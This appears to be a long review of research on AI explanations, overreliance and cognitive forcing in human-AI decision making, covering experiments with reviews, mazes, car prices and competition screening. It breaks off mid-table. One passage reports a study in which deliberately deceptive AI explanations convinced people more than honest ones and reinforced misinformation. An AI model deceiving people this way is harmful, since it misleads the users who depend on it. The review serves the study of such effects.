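# AI explanations and cognitive forcing: effects on accuracy, reliance, learning and satisfaction

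## AI advice, explanations and the ways studies score them

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such systems, and a common argument for leaving the final choice to a person is that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Designers have tried to help people do this by showing the reasons behind the system's answer. They have also tried cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt quick judgement and prompt analysis, such as having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

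In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and proposed a swap, with scores for how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar the two flavours were. On some plates, the researchers made the AI miss the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and propose replacing the one with the second most, which was already low in carbohydrates. In an invented example, the AI would leave rice off its list for a plate of rice, salmon and broccoli, and propose replacing the broccoli. Both scores could be accurate for that swap, so a person could notice the error only by checking the list against the photograph.

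The proposed swap is the AI's recommendation, or advice. The list and the scores are its explanation, which here means anything a system shows to support a recommendation.

### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

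Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the person replaces the broccoli. Underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so it can only be judged across a series of cases. Someone who accepts every recommendation gets every right-advice case (an item on which the AI is correct) right and every wrong-advice case wrong. If the AI is right three times in four, that person scores 75% without needing to look at the plates.

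Rejecting wrong advice also doesn't guarantee a correct answer when a question has more than two options. The meal task offers about ten ingredients, so a person can reject the AI's wrong choice and pick another wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues count such answers separately, as human error.

The table doesn't record what the person would have answered alone, so it can't distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how 22 experiments handled this in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten score roughly as the table does. Another ten compare the person's answers before and after the advice, and give credit only for switching from a wrong answer to right advice or for keeping a right answer against wrong advice. The other two measure whether the AI's influence improved or damaged the decision. Each approach has its own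 formulas for turning counts into scores. Alongside these finer measures, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two cruder ones that don't account for whether the AI was right: the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

A more basic objection is that grading by outcome penalizes people for bad luck. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person accepts advice from an AI that can be expected to do better than the person would. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A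 Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this precise by comparing the person with an ideal rational decision-maker who sees the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the case. By their definition, a person overrelies if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would when the two answers differ. They separately measure the loss from siding with the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but on the wrong cases.

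The objection is strongest for forecasts, such as whether a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither party can see. It is much weaker for the meal, where a careful look at the plate would reveal the mistake. Most experiments still grade by outcome, and the terms in the table are defined that way.

### Kinds of explanation

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys the experiments in this field and separates explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single recommendation. Most experiments on reliance concern explanations of a single recommendation.

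Explanations of how an AI classified a text usually highlight words in it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a beer review was positive or negative, and coloured the words that most influenced the AI's classification. They coloured the words in the review itself so that readers did not have to look back and forth between the review and a separate explanation.

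Feature scores do the same for data in a table. When a model predicts a house price, each feature, such as plot size or number of rooms, gets a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. In a simple linear model, these numbers come straight from the model's weights. For a model too complicated to read, software has to estimate them afterwards. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's predictions for inputs similar to the case being explained, and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Another, SHAP, adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the prediction changes when each feature is added. Both methods are approximations, so their scores can misdescribe the model.

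The same feature scores can be shown in different forms. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. They showed different groups the same kind of feature scores as red and green highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

A confidence figure is the probability that the model attaches to its own answer. It is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right, and Lai and colleagues warn that some deep learning models are prone to overconfidence. Studies differ on whether they treat the figure as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues showed it to participants in their "no explanation" comparison condition, so their experiment tests whether highlights or written reasons add anything beyond the confidence figure.

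Written rationales give reasons in sentences, written by either the model or a human expert. Bansal and colleagues used them for logic questions from the American law school admission test, because highlighting words in a passage cannot easily show that one statement contradicts another. Less common kinds of explanation include similar past cases with known outcomes, and counterfactuals, which state what would have to be different for the answer to change (for example, a loan applicant would have been approved with $10,000 more income).

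All of these were developed in the hope that a bad reason would expose a bad answer. The best-known example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. For that paper, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, and an explanation that marks the snowy background as the reason for "wolf" makes that flaw immediately visible.

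The example makes the hope look somewhat better founded than it is. The reason is absurd, and the viewer is judging whether to trust the classifier in general, which is easier than judging whether to accept a particular answer. Fok and Weld point to two ways in which judging an answer by its explanation can fail. The AI may be wrong for a believable reason, as with the accurate scores for the broccoli. It may also be right for a bad reason. The snow detector correctly labels a wolf in snow, so a person who rejects that answer because of the explanation makes a mistake.

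### The usual experiment

Researchers recruit participants, usually online, and randomly assign them to versions of an interface, which they use to work through similar items. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the interface is the likely cause. The baseline for a forcing design is usually simple explainable AI, which shows the recommendation and explanation together, with no forcing step. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, the average study had about 309 participants, and 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. This limits what the experiments can show about doctors or judges, who know more and have more at stake.

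The AI may be a working model or a simulation in which the researchers write the advice themselves. In both cases they usually fix its error rate, because a very accurate system would give too little wrong advice to study. Spillner and colleagues had this problem because even simple models got more than 95% of their student cases right, while people working alone got a little under 70%. In one round, the researchers therefore decided in advance which 11 of 15 recommendations would be right (73%), then chose feature scores to match. In the next round, they used a real model and limited its training data until it was equally inaccurate.

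An experiment that never gives wrong advice can still be used to study learning, but it cannot measure overreliance because participants have no wrong recommendations to accept. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) told participants that their meal-analysing assistant was "right most of the time but not always", but made it right every time because they were interested in learning.

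To know whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need an answer from before the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected one. But asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, then letting them revise it, is itself a forcing design, called the answer-first design. Many experiments on explanations therefore use a forcing design, and people who see the advice straight away may well rely on it more than these participants did.

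Comparing people who receive AI advice with people who work unaided, ideally on the same items, shows how much the advice helped or hurt. Comparing them with the AI alone shows how they did relative to accepting all its answers unchecked. When a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, researchers call this complementary performance. This standard is demanding, and it is nearly impossible to meet when the AI is far more accurate than the participants, because accepting all its advice is then close to the best they can do. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI and people had comparable accuracy.

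Two people can rely on an AI equally appropriately and still differ in complementary performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Alone, one person is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Both accept the correct advice and solve the rest themselves, so the first reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and the second 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

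### Why people might skip the explanation

None of these explanations can expose an error to someone who does not examine the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest why people might not, using dual-process theory from psychology, which separates quick, automatic judgement (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). Checking an explanation against the case requires slow analysis, and people tend to avoid effort. On this hypothesis, users rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead follow a rule of thumb about how good the AI is overall. An explanation may then make the AI seem more competent, whatever the explanation contains. The remedy comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs aim to stop doctors from settling on a first impression.

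Psychologists dispute dual-process theory itself. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reports that the traits said to define each system do not always occur together, and that some researchers think quick and slow thinking differ only in degree. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* describes a disagreement about whether analysis steps in only when something calls for it or runs alongside intuition and competes with it. Forcing designs fit the first view most naturally. The practical claim that people check too little when checking is hard work does not require two separate systems.

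Other accounts are possible. People may weigh the effort of checking against how much they value a right answer, so skipping an explanation in a low-paid online task could be sensible. Guo and colleagues add that a person may hold a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right, and telling people its accuracy might correct that belief where a forcing step would not. A person who has already committed to an answer may also reject the AI's out of attachment to their own, without analysing either. Less overreliance under a forcing design is consistent with more than one of these accounts.

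If cognitive forcing works by demanding thought, it may suit some people better than others. Studies test this by measuring need for cognition, which Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, describe as people's tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking. It is a stable trait and not a direct measure of ability. The established questionnaire has 18 items. Coelho and colleagues shortened it to six, and Buçinca and colleagues used four.

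### What studies measure

Overall accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. It mostly reflects right-advice cases, because the AI in most experiments is right more often than not. Accuracy on wrong-advice cases is the share of final answers that are right when the AI erred. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with and without written explanations, reports right-advice and wrong-advice cases separately. Learning is what people can do afterwards without help. Gajos and Mamykina test for incidental learning, knowledge gained as a by-product of doing the task, by asking about each nutrition fact (for instance, that avocados are a significant source of fat) once before the AI's help, once with it and once after. Reasoning quality is how sound a person's own justification is, whether or not the answer is right. Participants rate trust, effort and satisfaction in questionnaires,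 marking their agreement with statements such as "I would like to use this system frequently" on a five-point scale. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can distrust a system but still accept its advice when short of time.

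## Why explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice

### How an explanation persuades

A beer review might begin by praising the drink's golden colour and end by complaining that it tastes of soap. Suppose an AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The AI seems competent because the highlighted words are in the review and are positive. The complaint isn't highlighted, so to find it the reader has to go through the rest of the review, which is the work they hoped the AI would save them. The highlights make "positive" easier to accept, and they would do so equally if the whole review were favourable and the label correct.

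People can take an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it closely, as Spillner and colleagues discovered by accident. In their experiment on predicting which students would drop out, they hid an instruction in one of the explanations to identify people who were not taking the task seriously. It told participants to choose the answer that went against both the student's data and the AI. Among those who had already passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Yet the participants did about as well as people in an earlier lab session, and those who made their final decision in under two seconds were no less accurate than those who took longer. The participants seem to have been trying, but to have only glanced at the explanations.

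The 87% probably overstates how often people skip explanations. The researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. Across all the cases, participants took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, so they may read more carefully when it disagrees. Still, even explanations that add no useful information can increase people's trust, according to earlier research on such "placebic" explanations cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

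Reasons can also persuade by their content. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each person chose between three AI advisers built around that person's values. The most popular adviser, with 40% of the choices, gave reasons that matched the person's values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Such dilemmas have no right answer, so the experiment cannot measure overreliance. It suggests that people judge an adviser's reasons separately from its recommendation, and that appealing reasons can outweigh an unwelcome conclusion.

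Most explanations give only the case for the recommended answer. Bansal and colleagues connect this to psychology research in which people who heard an explanation for a conclusion came to agree with it, even when the explanation was wrong. They also mention truth-default theory, which holds that people assume a speaker is being truthful unless something makes them suspicious. An explanation with only supporting evidence gives them little reason for suspicion. Many interfaces make this worse by showing the explanation together with the advice, so people see the AI's argument before they have formed their own view, and first impressions tend to anchor later judgement.

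Checking an explanation takes effort, and some people use explanations to save effort. Bansal and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had used the AI. Among those who mentioned the explanations, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% said they had used the highlights to check the AI's reasoning. On the law school admission test (LSAT) questions, where checking means working through a logical argument, the figure was 2%.

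### Explanations against a confidence figure

In several earlier experiments, people had made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their score.

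This is why the researchers matched the AI's accuracy to people's. They recruited 1,626 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 566 worked on beer reviews, 552 on book reviews and 508 on LSAT questions. Participants judged 50 reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 four-option LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. In the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it. They also learned after each review whether their answer was correct.

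One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups saw both of these and an explanation. Around 100 people used each version of the interface.

On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were 89% accurate, which is complementary performance because they beat both solo scores. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not significantly change accuracy (88%, p = .24). In the other two tasks, people with the recommendation and confidence figure also achieved complementary performance, and explanations again made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

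This flat average combined two opposite changes. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The beer reviews have only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that people accepted more wrong advice. On the LSAT questions, it could also mean that some people rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one.

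The changes cancelled out because the AI was usually right. It was correct on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the first group roughly offsets a loss of five points on the second. None of the researchers' four hypotheses concerned this split, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of overall accuracy. But the researchers had seen the same pattern in a pilot with 150 people and a simpler AI, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

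### The exception for book reviews

On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this had to do with the AI's errors on books, most of which were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned the correct answer each time, so they could see the AI fail on reviews they could judge themselves. One wrote that they had stopped taking the advice after two incorrect answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging books said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

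This account explains why explanations did no harm better than it explains why they helped, because people in the confidence-only group saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback. The researchers caution that other differences between the tasks could have contributed. The exception does at least show that adding an explanation does not always lead people to accept more wrong advice.

### Explaining two answers, and explaining better

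If explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice because they are one-sided, showing the evidence for both answers should reduce the problem. Some groups therefore also saw the words that supported the other answer, highlighted in a second colour. In the pilot, this weakened the effect of explanations, presumably because it made people consider the alternative. In the main experiment, overall accuracy on all three tasks was similar whether people saw explanations for one answer or for both.

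Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the strengths of both with adaptive explanations. The interface explained only the AI's answer when the AI was relatively confident, and both answers when it was less confident. They set the confidence threshold so that it split each set of 50 reviews in half. Seven of the AI's eight errors were among its less confident answers, so most of its errors came with explanations for both answers. As intended, people given adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less often on these less confident items than people who saw explanations only for its answer. On beer reviews, adaptive explanations led to better accuracy than one-sided explanations when the AI was wrong, and better accuracy than two-sided ones when it was right.

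Even so, overall accuracy was no higher than with the confidence figure alone. Of the AI's 25 less confident answers, 18 were right, so people who trusted all of them less would reject some right answers as well as some wrong ones. They needed to identify the seven wrong answers, and a highlighted counter-argument doesn't show which those are. The adaptive design also didn't help with the AI's one confident error.

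Better explanations didn't solve the problem either. For the reviews, one of the researchers replaced the software's highlights with a short, convincing phrase for each answer, but accuracy did not change significantly. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves because they found no software that could produce reasonable ones. They condensed a test-preparation book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences, then wrote supporting arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at a similar length.

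The arguments for wrong LSAT recommendations therefore sounded as good as the arguments for right ones. This made the task a hard test of explanations, since people could only find an error by working through the logic. A fluent language model can now similarly write a plausible argument for any answer.

Participants liked the expert explanations even though the explanations did not make them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert version of the adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance.

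### Explanations against a bare recommendation

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measures what explanations add to a bare recommendation, whereas Bansal and colleagues measured what they add to a confidence figure. In this experiment, 240 people from Germany and Austria saw photographs of a used car, its specifications and the AI's advice, then judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and three independent car experts decided the correct answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

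Half of the participants saw a short written explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw the AI's verdicts on the price based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. Each person judged 16 cars, spent at least 20 seconds on each, and never learned whether an answer was right. The table gives the results for each addition, averaged across participants who did and did not see the other.

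| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Photo and specification verdicts added | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people accept more right advice, by nearly five points (p = .007). Rejection of wrong advice fell by about two points, but that could easily be chance (p = .515), so this experiment doesn't show that explanations made people accept more wrong advice. It also found no evidence that explanations helped people reject it. A modest effect in either direction remains possible, because only a quarter of the cases involved wrong advice, which makes the estimate imprecise.

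Showing the separate verdicts increased overreliance, with people rejecting wrong advice about six percentage points less often (p = .040). The increase came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where seeing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People took agreement as confirmation, but it was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, so people did not take disagreement as a warning.

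Unlike Bansal and colleagues, these researchers found that explanations improved overall accuracy, raising the odds of a correct answer by about 16% (one-sided p = .025). The results may differ because of how accurate the AI was compared with the people using it. In all four versions of the car task, people scored between 62% and 67%, well below the AI's 75%, so accepting more advice raised their score even though they were no better at spotting mistakes. People have less to gain from agreeing with the AI more often when they already outperform it, as people shown its confidence did on beer reviews.

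The form of an explanation can also matter more than its content. Spillner and colleagues collected people's first answers before showing them the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed, a paragraph of text multiplied the odds that the person would switch to the AI's answer by about 6.5, compared with no explanation. A bar chart multiplied them by 4.9, and coloured highlights had no significant effect, even though all three gave the same kind of feature scores. The estimates are rough, and the true figure for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to nearly 22.

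Participants distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. They switched in 48% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. But people with no prior experience of AI who received text explanations switched in 77% and 73% of cases. Across all formats, people without AI experience switched in an average of 40% of cases when the AI was wrong, so text seems to have led them to accept far more wrong advice. People with AI experience who read the same texts switched in 51% and 37% of cases. Spillner and colleagues made these comparisons after the fact and did not test this breakdown, so it is suggestive at best.

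### Written rationales in a real selection process

Participants in these experiments could in principle have found the right answer, but many real decisions are less clear. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested written rationales at MIT Solve, a programme that runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 people to decide which of 48 entries, taken from the 531 in its 2024 health equity competition, should go through to the next round. Of these, 72 people were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates from outside it.

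Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with those recommendations and a written rationale for each. They had two and a half minutes per entry. GPT-4 judged every entry on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the project had at least reached the prototype stage. MIT Solve's screeners considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

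GPT-4 recommended passing 42% of the entries, while people working alone passed 68%. People who saw its recommendations passed 62%, and people who also saw the rationales passed 57%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help moved people towards GPT-4's recommendation, compared with working alone.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
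| Pass | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| Reject on a criterion of opinion | 20.3 | 31.8 |

The rationale made a significant difference only to recommended rejections based on opinion (p = .006). People also agreed least with these recommendations when working alone, rejecting only 24% of the entries concerned. Staff and reviewers were as susceptible as the students.

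The pattern fits the idea that explanations persuade most when they are hard to check. A screener can look in the application for a prototype but can't look up whether the project is "good enough", so GPT-4's argument on that point goes unchallenged. Data on mouse clicks give this some support. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a factual criterion and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

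Following a recommendation to reject a weak entry is correct, so none of this establishes overreliance. A rationale might have pointed out a real flaw that a hurried screener had missed. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges. People who saw only the recommendation selected better entries than both people working alone and people who also saw the rationales. A second paper from the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports more favorable results for rationales. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI help outperformed people working alone. Here too, though, adding rationales increased compliance without improving the quality of the selection.

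A revised version from 2026 goes further, according to the business press. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that rationales substantially increased the number of entries that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have passed. This would be acceptance of wrong advice in the strict sense. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that screeners also passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected. Whether this trade is bad depends on how much harm each mistake does. A competition looking for unusual ideas may lose more by rejecting a promising entry than by giving a poor one a second look.

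### Fluent and misleading explanations

The rationales at MIT Solve differ from highlighted words or feature scores, which are meant to measure what influenced the model. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generates its rationale as plausible text, which gives no real insight into how the model reached its verdict. It can produce an equally fluent rationale for a wrong verdict. Many newer models also display a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people use this reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer, though the answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

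SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments on language-model advice by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues. People caught the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when they saw a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when they saw the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. This widely repeated result should be treated with caution, because in August 2026 the researchers reported that the differences between their four kinds of support were not significant (p = .055, just above the usual cut-off of .05). They also dropped the paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", and now conclude that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

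A gap of that size matters, but it is between an explanation and a probability, and a probability can itself help people find mistakes by showing which answers are less likely to be right. We cannot tell from the two figures alone whether the explanation made people worse at catching errors than if they had seen only the answer. PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy* summarises another experiment that used the AI's predictions alone as its baseline. In that experiment, written explanations increased reliance without significantly improving accuracy, and the more persuasive ones may have made it harder for people to recognise correct predictions.

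*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested explanations that were misleading on purpose. People rated the accuracy of statements with the help of AI feedback, and learned only at the end that some of it was deceptive. Deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did, and could strengthen belief in misinformation. This is direct evidence that an explanation can make people believe something false. It is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, where the AI's explanation is wrong but not designed to deceive.

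How far people resist a wrong explanation may depend on what they know. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 asked laypeople and primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from images. The help they received included a bare AI prediction and a text explanation from a language model (DHInsights, 2026). Zewe (2026) reports that the laypeople deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while the physicians were more likely to catch its errors. At MIT Solve, expertise did not protect screeners in this way. This may be because a doctor can check what the AI says against the lesion in the picture, whereas a screener has no comparable way to check the claim that a project isn't good enough.

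## When explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes

Most of the explanations described so far saved people little work, because they still had to read the review or work through the logic to check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why such explanations fail. In their view, people accept wrong advice partly by choice, because checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation that makes checking easy should therefore reduce overreliance without any forcing step.

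### The choice between checking and accepting

Someone who receives AI advice can accept it unchecked with almost no effort, ignore it and solve the problem themselves, or check it, using the explanation if there is one. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh the likely benefit of each option against the effort it takes, often without being aware of it, and choose the one with the best balance of benefit and effort. The benefit may be money, professional success or avoiding a serious mistake.

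Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Always accepting the AI's answer earns 8 cents per question on average, so being right every time is worth only 2 cents more. A person who values the effort of solving a problem at 5 cents therefore does better to accept the AI's answer.

Now suppose an explanation cuts the effort of checking to half a cent. One time in five, the person finds a mistake and has to solve the problem after all. Checking therefore costs 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 cents on average, which is less than the 2 cents the person gains from it, so the person checks.

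Changing the figures gives the account's main predictions:

- **Task difficulty.** If solving the problem costs only 1 cent, people will solve it with or without an explanation, so the explanation has little overreliance to remove. It should help more on harder tasks.
- **Explanation difficulty.** If the explanation is so hard to follow that checking costs as much as solving, people will go back to accepting. Explanations that are easier to use should reduce overreliance more.
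- **Payment.** If a right answer earns 50 cents, being right every time is worth 10 cents more than accepting everything, and even solving the problem by hand pays off. Higher rewards should reduce overreliance.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions by asking online participants to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI recommended an exit, and in some versions it also highlighted its path on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without it.

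| What the researchers varied | Participants | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced it on hard mazes, with no clear change on easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340 | Lower with the highlighted path on medium and hard mazes |
| Five kinds of help on hard mazes | 286 | None at all when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
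| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer on hard mazes | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |
| Payment offered for working with or without the explanation | 76 | Not the outcome of interest |

The experiments involved 731 different people, because the second and third reused data from earlier ones.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the recommendation for 100 credits and doing it with an added explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment to find the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In both comparisons, they gave up more where the explanation, on this account, saves more effort.

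The researchers had expected the highlighted path to reduce overreliance on medium mazes as well as hard ones. The estimate for medium mazes was in the predicted direction, but its margin of error included zero, so the prediction was not confirmed. Under the researchers' account, explanations should help once a task is hard enough, but there is no way to tell in advance how hard that is.

The written directions describe the same kind of path as the highlights, but people who received them accepted wrong advice about as often as people who received no explanation, in a comparison the researchers had not planned. People needed information they could use without tracing every step through the maze. The directions, which few people could easily use, also did not increase overreliance, as they might have if any explanation made the AI seem more competent.

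The blue path produced the most striking result, but only 15 people saw it, and each received about three wrong recommendations. It is also an unusual kind of help, because software that can turn a path blue where it crosses a wall has already found the mistake and could withhold the answer.

The same people accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was larger, which supports the idea that overreliance is partly a choice. But increasing the bonus fifty-fold had less than half the estimated effect of adding the highlighted path.

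A maze suits this account unusually well because the path is a complete argument for the answer, and a wrong path always contains a visible error. The researchers also tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by never telling people how accurate the AI was. In pilot tests, small changes such as adding a progress bar could alter the results. The experiments establish that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not how often ordinary explanations do.

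Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. They suggest that the reviews may have been too easy and the explanations of the LSAT questions too complicated. Both are plausible, but without a separate measure of effort, almost any failure could be blamed on one or the other. The account is also better at explaining why an explanation might not help than why people sometimes accept *more* wrong advice when they are given one. That probably happens only if the explanation also makes the AI seem more reliable.

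### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In a related argument, Fok and Weld hold that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They illustrate this with two explanations, both consisting of highlighted text.

In one example, someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia-style article that says so. A reader who trusts the article can confirm the answer from that sentence. If the AI had instead answered "Munich" and highlighted a later sentence saying that the family moved to Munich in 1880, the reader would see at once that the sentence doesn't support the answer. They would still have to find the birthplace, but they would not have accepted the mistake.

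The other works like the beer review with the highlighted praise. The AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what the model weighed, but the reader can't tell from them whether the rest of the review outweighs the praise.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, whether an explanation lets people verify the AI's answer matters much more than whether it is faithful. Researchers often want faithful explanations, which accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But a list of all the weights in a large linear model is faithful, and nobody could use it to check an answer. An argument that the AI composed afterwards can prove the answer right even if it has nothing to do with how the AI reached it. Faithfulness matters more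 to someone debugging the model or judging how it will perform on new cases.

Explanations help most in tasks that resemble NP-complete problems, which are thought to be slow to solve but are quick to check once someone supplies a solution. The AI can find a solution and the person can check it. The team can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

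Small changes to a task can remove this advantage. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must pick the exit with the shortest route. Highlighting a path to that exit shows that a route exists, but not that the routes to the other two exits are longer. They predict that this explanation would not help people outperform both the AI alone and people alone, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

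Whether a reader can use an explanation to verify the AI's answer also depends on the reader and the question. The reader has to know what a valid solution looks like, which may be why the physicians in the skin-diagnosis study caught errors that laypeople missed. Some answers, such as a forecast that a borrower will repay a loan, can't be verified from any explanation.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people achieved complementary performance with it. The two matched closely:

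| | Complementary performance | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 |
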